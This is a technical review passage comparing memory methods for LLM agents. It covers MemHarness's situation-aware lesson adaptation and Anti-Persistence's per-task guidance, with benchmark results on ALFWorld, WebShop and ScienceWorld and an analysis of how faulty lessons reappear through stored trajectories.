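A written condition is fixed when the lesson is stored. In *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead judges whether a lesson fits when it needs one. MemHarness stores each lesson with a description of the situation it came from. When the agent asks for help, it receives three lessons, compares the situations they came from with the current one, and writes a version that fits. If none applies, it relies on its own reasoning. Insight-to-Solve makes a similar comparison between two questions, but MemHarness can do it several times during a task.

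In one task, an agent had to heat a mug, and the retrieved lesson was to search the countertops and sink after finding several cabinets and drawers empty. The agent followed the lesson when drawer 5 was empty, but when the researchers changed the observation so that drawer 5 held a mug, it rejected the lesson and took the mug. In a shopping task with a $50 limit, it followed the advice to click "Buy Now" when a shirt was $19.99 and rejected the advice when the shirt was $59.99.

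This ability requires training. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for completing the whole task, so the method changes the model's weights as well as its prompt. The trained agent succeeded on 85.2% of ALFWorld tasks, averaged over the six task types, compared with 76.4% for the same model trained without memory and 70.1% for one trained with unedited lessons in its prompt. On WebShop, the figures were 75.6%, 66.1% and 72.6%.

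Much of the gain came from the training itself. With memory switched off during the test, the MemHarness agent still scored 83.0% on ALFWorld. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the lessons without this training, the score was 77.7%, lower than the 79.6% with unedited lessons. Prompting alone evidently isn't enough to make a small model adapt lessons well.

The trained model was also unreliable at judging whether a lesson suited the situation. GPT-5.1 made small changes to 1,000 situations from each benchmark so that a suitable lesson became unsuitable. On ALFWorld, the trained model rejected only 6.4% of the unsuitable lessons, compared with 0.6% before the changes, and kept 37.3% of them word for word. On WebShop, it rejected 78.8% of the unsuitable lessons but also 72.1% of the suitable ones.

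### How a faulty lesson can return after deletion

The remaining approach stores no lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that a stored lesson can return after it is deleted, through what they call error reproduction. For example, a faulty lesson might be to open every drawer before looking on the countertops. An agent follows it, opens six drawers, finds the mug on a countertop and finishes the task, so the harness stores the trajectory as a success. Later, a model looking for lessons in the successful trajectories sees a drawer search before each success and writes the same lesson again. Deleting the original lesson doesn't prevent this, because the trajectories it shaped are still in the store.

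Error propagation, which Xiong and colleagues studied, is the direct reuse of a faulty record. In error reproduction, the fault passes through the agent's behaviour and reappears in a newly written lesson. The probability that an update produces and stores such a lesson is

$$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here *q* is the probability that the new lesson draws on a trajectory written with a faulty lesson in the prompt, *α* is the probability that the new lesson is then faulty too, and *η* is the probability that the store accepts it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one update in ten would add another faulty lesson in this way. Careful maintenance can reduce any of the three probabilities.

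The direct evidence for the effect is weak. The researchers marked a lesson as faulty if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of six settings, lessons with a faulty ancestor were more often faulty, by up to 55 points. But this test, like the score *Q*, penalises lessons about hard tasks, and a lesson's descendants will probably concern the same tasks. The researchers do not report how many lessons were in each group.

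### Writing guidance for one task and discarding it

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps only trajectories and their outcomes, along with a log of how the agent used past experience. For each new task, it chooses one of four modes:

- **None** puts the retrieved trajectories in the prompt as they are.
- **Imitation** has a model write out the patterns of action in successful trajectories and when they apply.
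- **Strategic** has a model turn successful trajectories into a plan with subgoals.
- **Corrective** has a model study failed trajectories, with one success for contrast, and write rules about what to avoid.

To choose a mode, the program looks up the ten most similar past attempts in the log. Each attempt has a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the guidance took an extra model call. The program gives each mode *μ* a score and picks the highest:

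$$U(\mu) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

The sums cover the similar attempts that used the mode. *r*ᵢ is an attempt's reward, and the weight *w*ᵢ is larger for more similar and more recent attempts. *N* is the number of attempts found, *n*_μ is the number that used the mode, and *c* is 0.5. The second term is an exploration bonus that favours modes the agent has seldom tried on similar tasks. An attempt's age has little effect on its weight, which takes about 350 further attempts to halve.

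Suppose the task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table, and the ten similar attempts all have equal weight.

| Mode | Attempts | Successes | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Imitation | 2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Strategic | 1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Corrective | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

For corrective guidance, the rewards are 0.95 and −0.05, which average 0.45, and the bonus is 0.5 × √(2.303/2) = 0.54. Direct use of trajectories has a higher average reward, but the program selects corrective guidance because the agent has tried it less often.

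The program then retrieves up to five failed attempts at similar tasks. In the paper's example, one agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, another put a potato on the table before heating it, and a third searched the cabinets for a microwave that was already in view. A model turns these failures into three rules, such as not to heat an object before picking it up, and the agent works with the rules in its prompt. Afterwards, the harness stores the trajectory, the outcome and the chosen mode, and deletes the rules. If the store contains no lessons, *η* is zero.

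The log is empty at the start, so the agent cycles through the modes for the first three rounds of training. After that, it picks a mode at random 10% of the time. If the past attempts are not similar enough to the new task, it uses the mode that has worked best overall.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then froze the store and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent over three runs. Under "Lessons", the agent stored and retrieved lessons, and under "Both", it also retrieved trajectories.

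| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
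| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ScienceWorld, its success rate was 52.6%, which amounts to about five more of the 60 test tasks than with stored trajectories and 11 more than with stored lessons. Both exceptions were with Gemma. On ALFWorld, Reflexion was ahead by about one task in 134. On ScienceWorld, storing both trajectories and lessons did better by 2.2 points, a small gap next to the 6.3-point standard deviation between Anti-Persistence's own runs. Gemma was the best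 of the three models without memory, and it also gained the least from using Anti-Persistence instead of stored trajectories, 3 points on average compared with about 8 for the other two.

The clearest test of discarding guidance after each task kept the method for writing it the same and changed only whether it was stored for later tasks. With Llama-4-Scout, storing the guidance lowered success from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, success fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Writing guidance did not increase the number of model calls. The agent averaged 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 to 10.2 for the other three kinds of store, though this count does not reflect the length of each call.

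Choosing among modes adaptively also helped. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it beat the best single mode on both ALFWorld (strategic guidance) and WebShop (imitation). The advantage may depend on well-chosen settings, however. On WebShop, the researchers tried eight other values for how fast old rewards fade and how many records the program retrieves. Success ranged from 44.7% to 50.0% with these values, below the 50.7% for plain stored trajectories, compared with 54.0% for the default settings.

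### What discarding guidance cannot fix

Bad guidance can affect later tasks even after the harness deletes it. If a temporary rule makes the agent search six drawers, the trajectory records the search, and a model may derive the same rule from it for the next task. Anti-Persistence makes this carryover less direct but does not prevent it. It also does not delete trajectories, so it lacks the protection that removing unhelpful ones can give when the judge is strict.

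The guidance also depends on the quality of the records behind it. If a calendar service has renamed a field, every stored success uses the old name, and new guidance written from those successes will probably repeat it. The program chooses a mode by how often it worked on similar tasks. It doesn't check whether the retrieved trajectories suit the new task, which MemHarness tries to do. Its rewards come from the benchmarks' success signals, and a lenient judge would make a poor mode look good.

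Discarding lessons also removes correct ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write matching pairs of correct and incorrect rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. Screening lessons with GPT-5.5 also raised the success of an agent that relied only on stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added a fixed set of the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence on WebShop, success fell from 56% to 44%, so a lesson that passes a check can still be worse than guidance written for the task.
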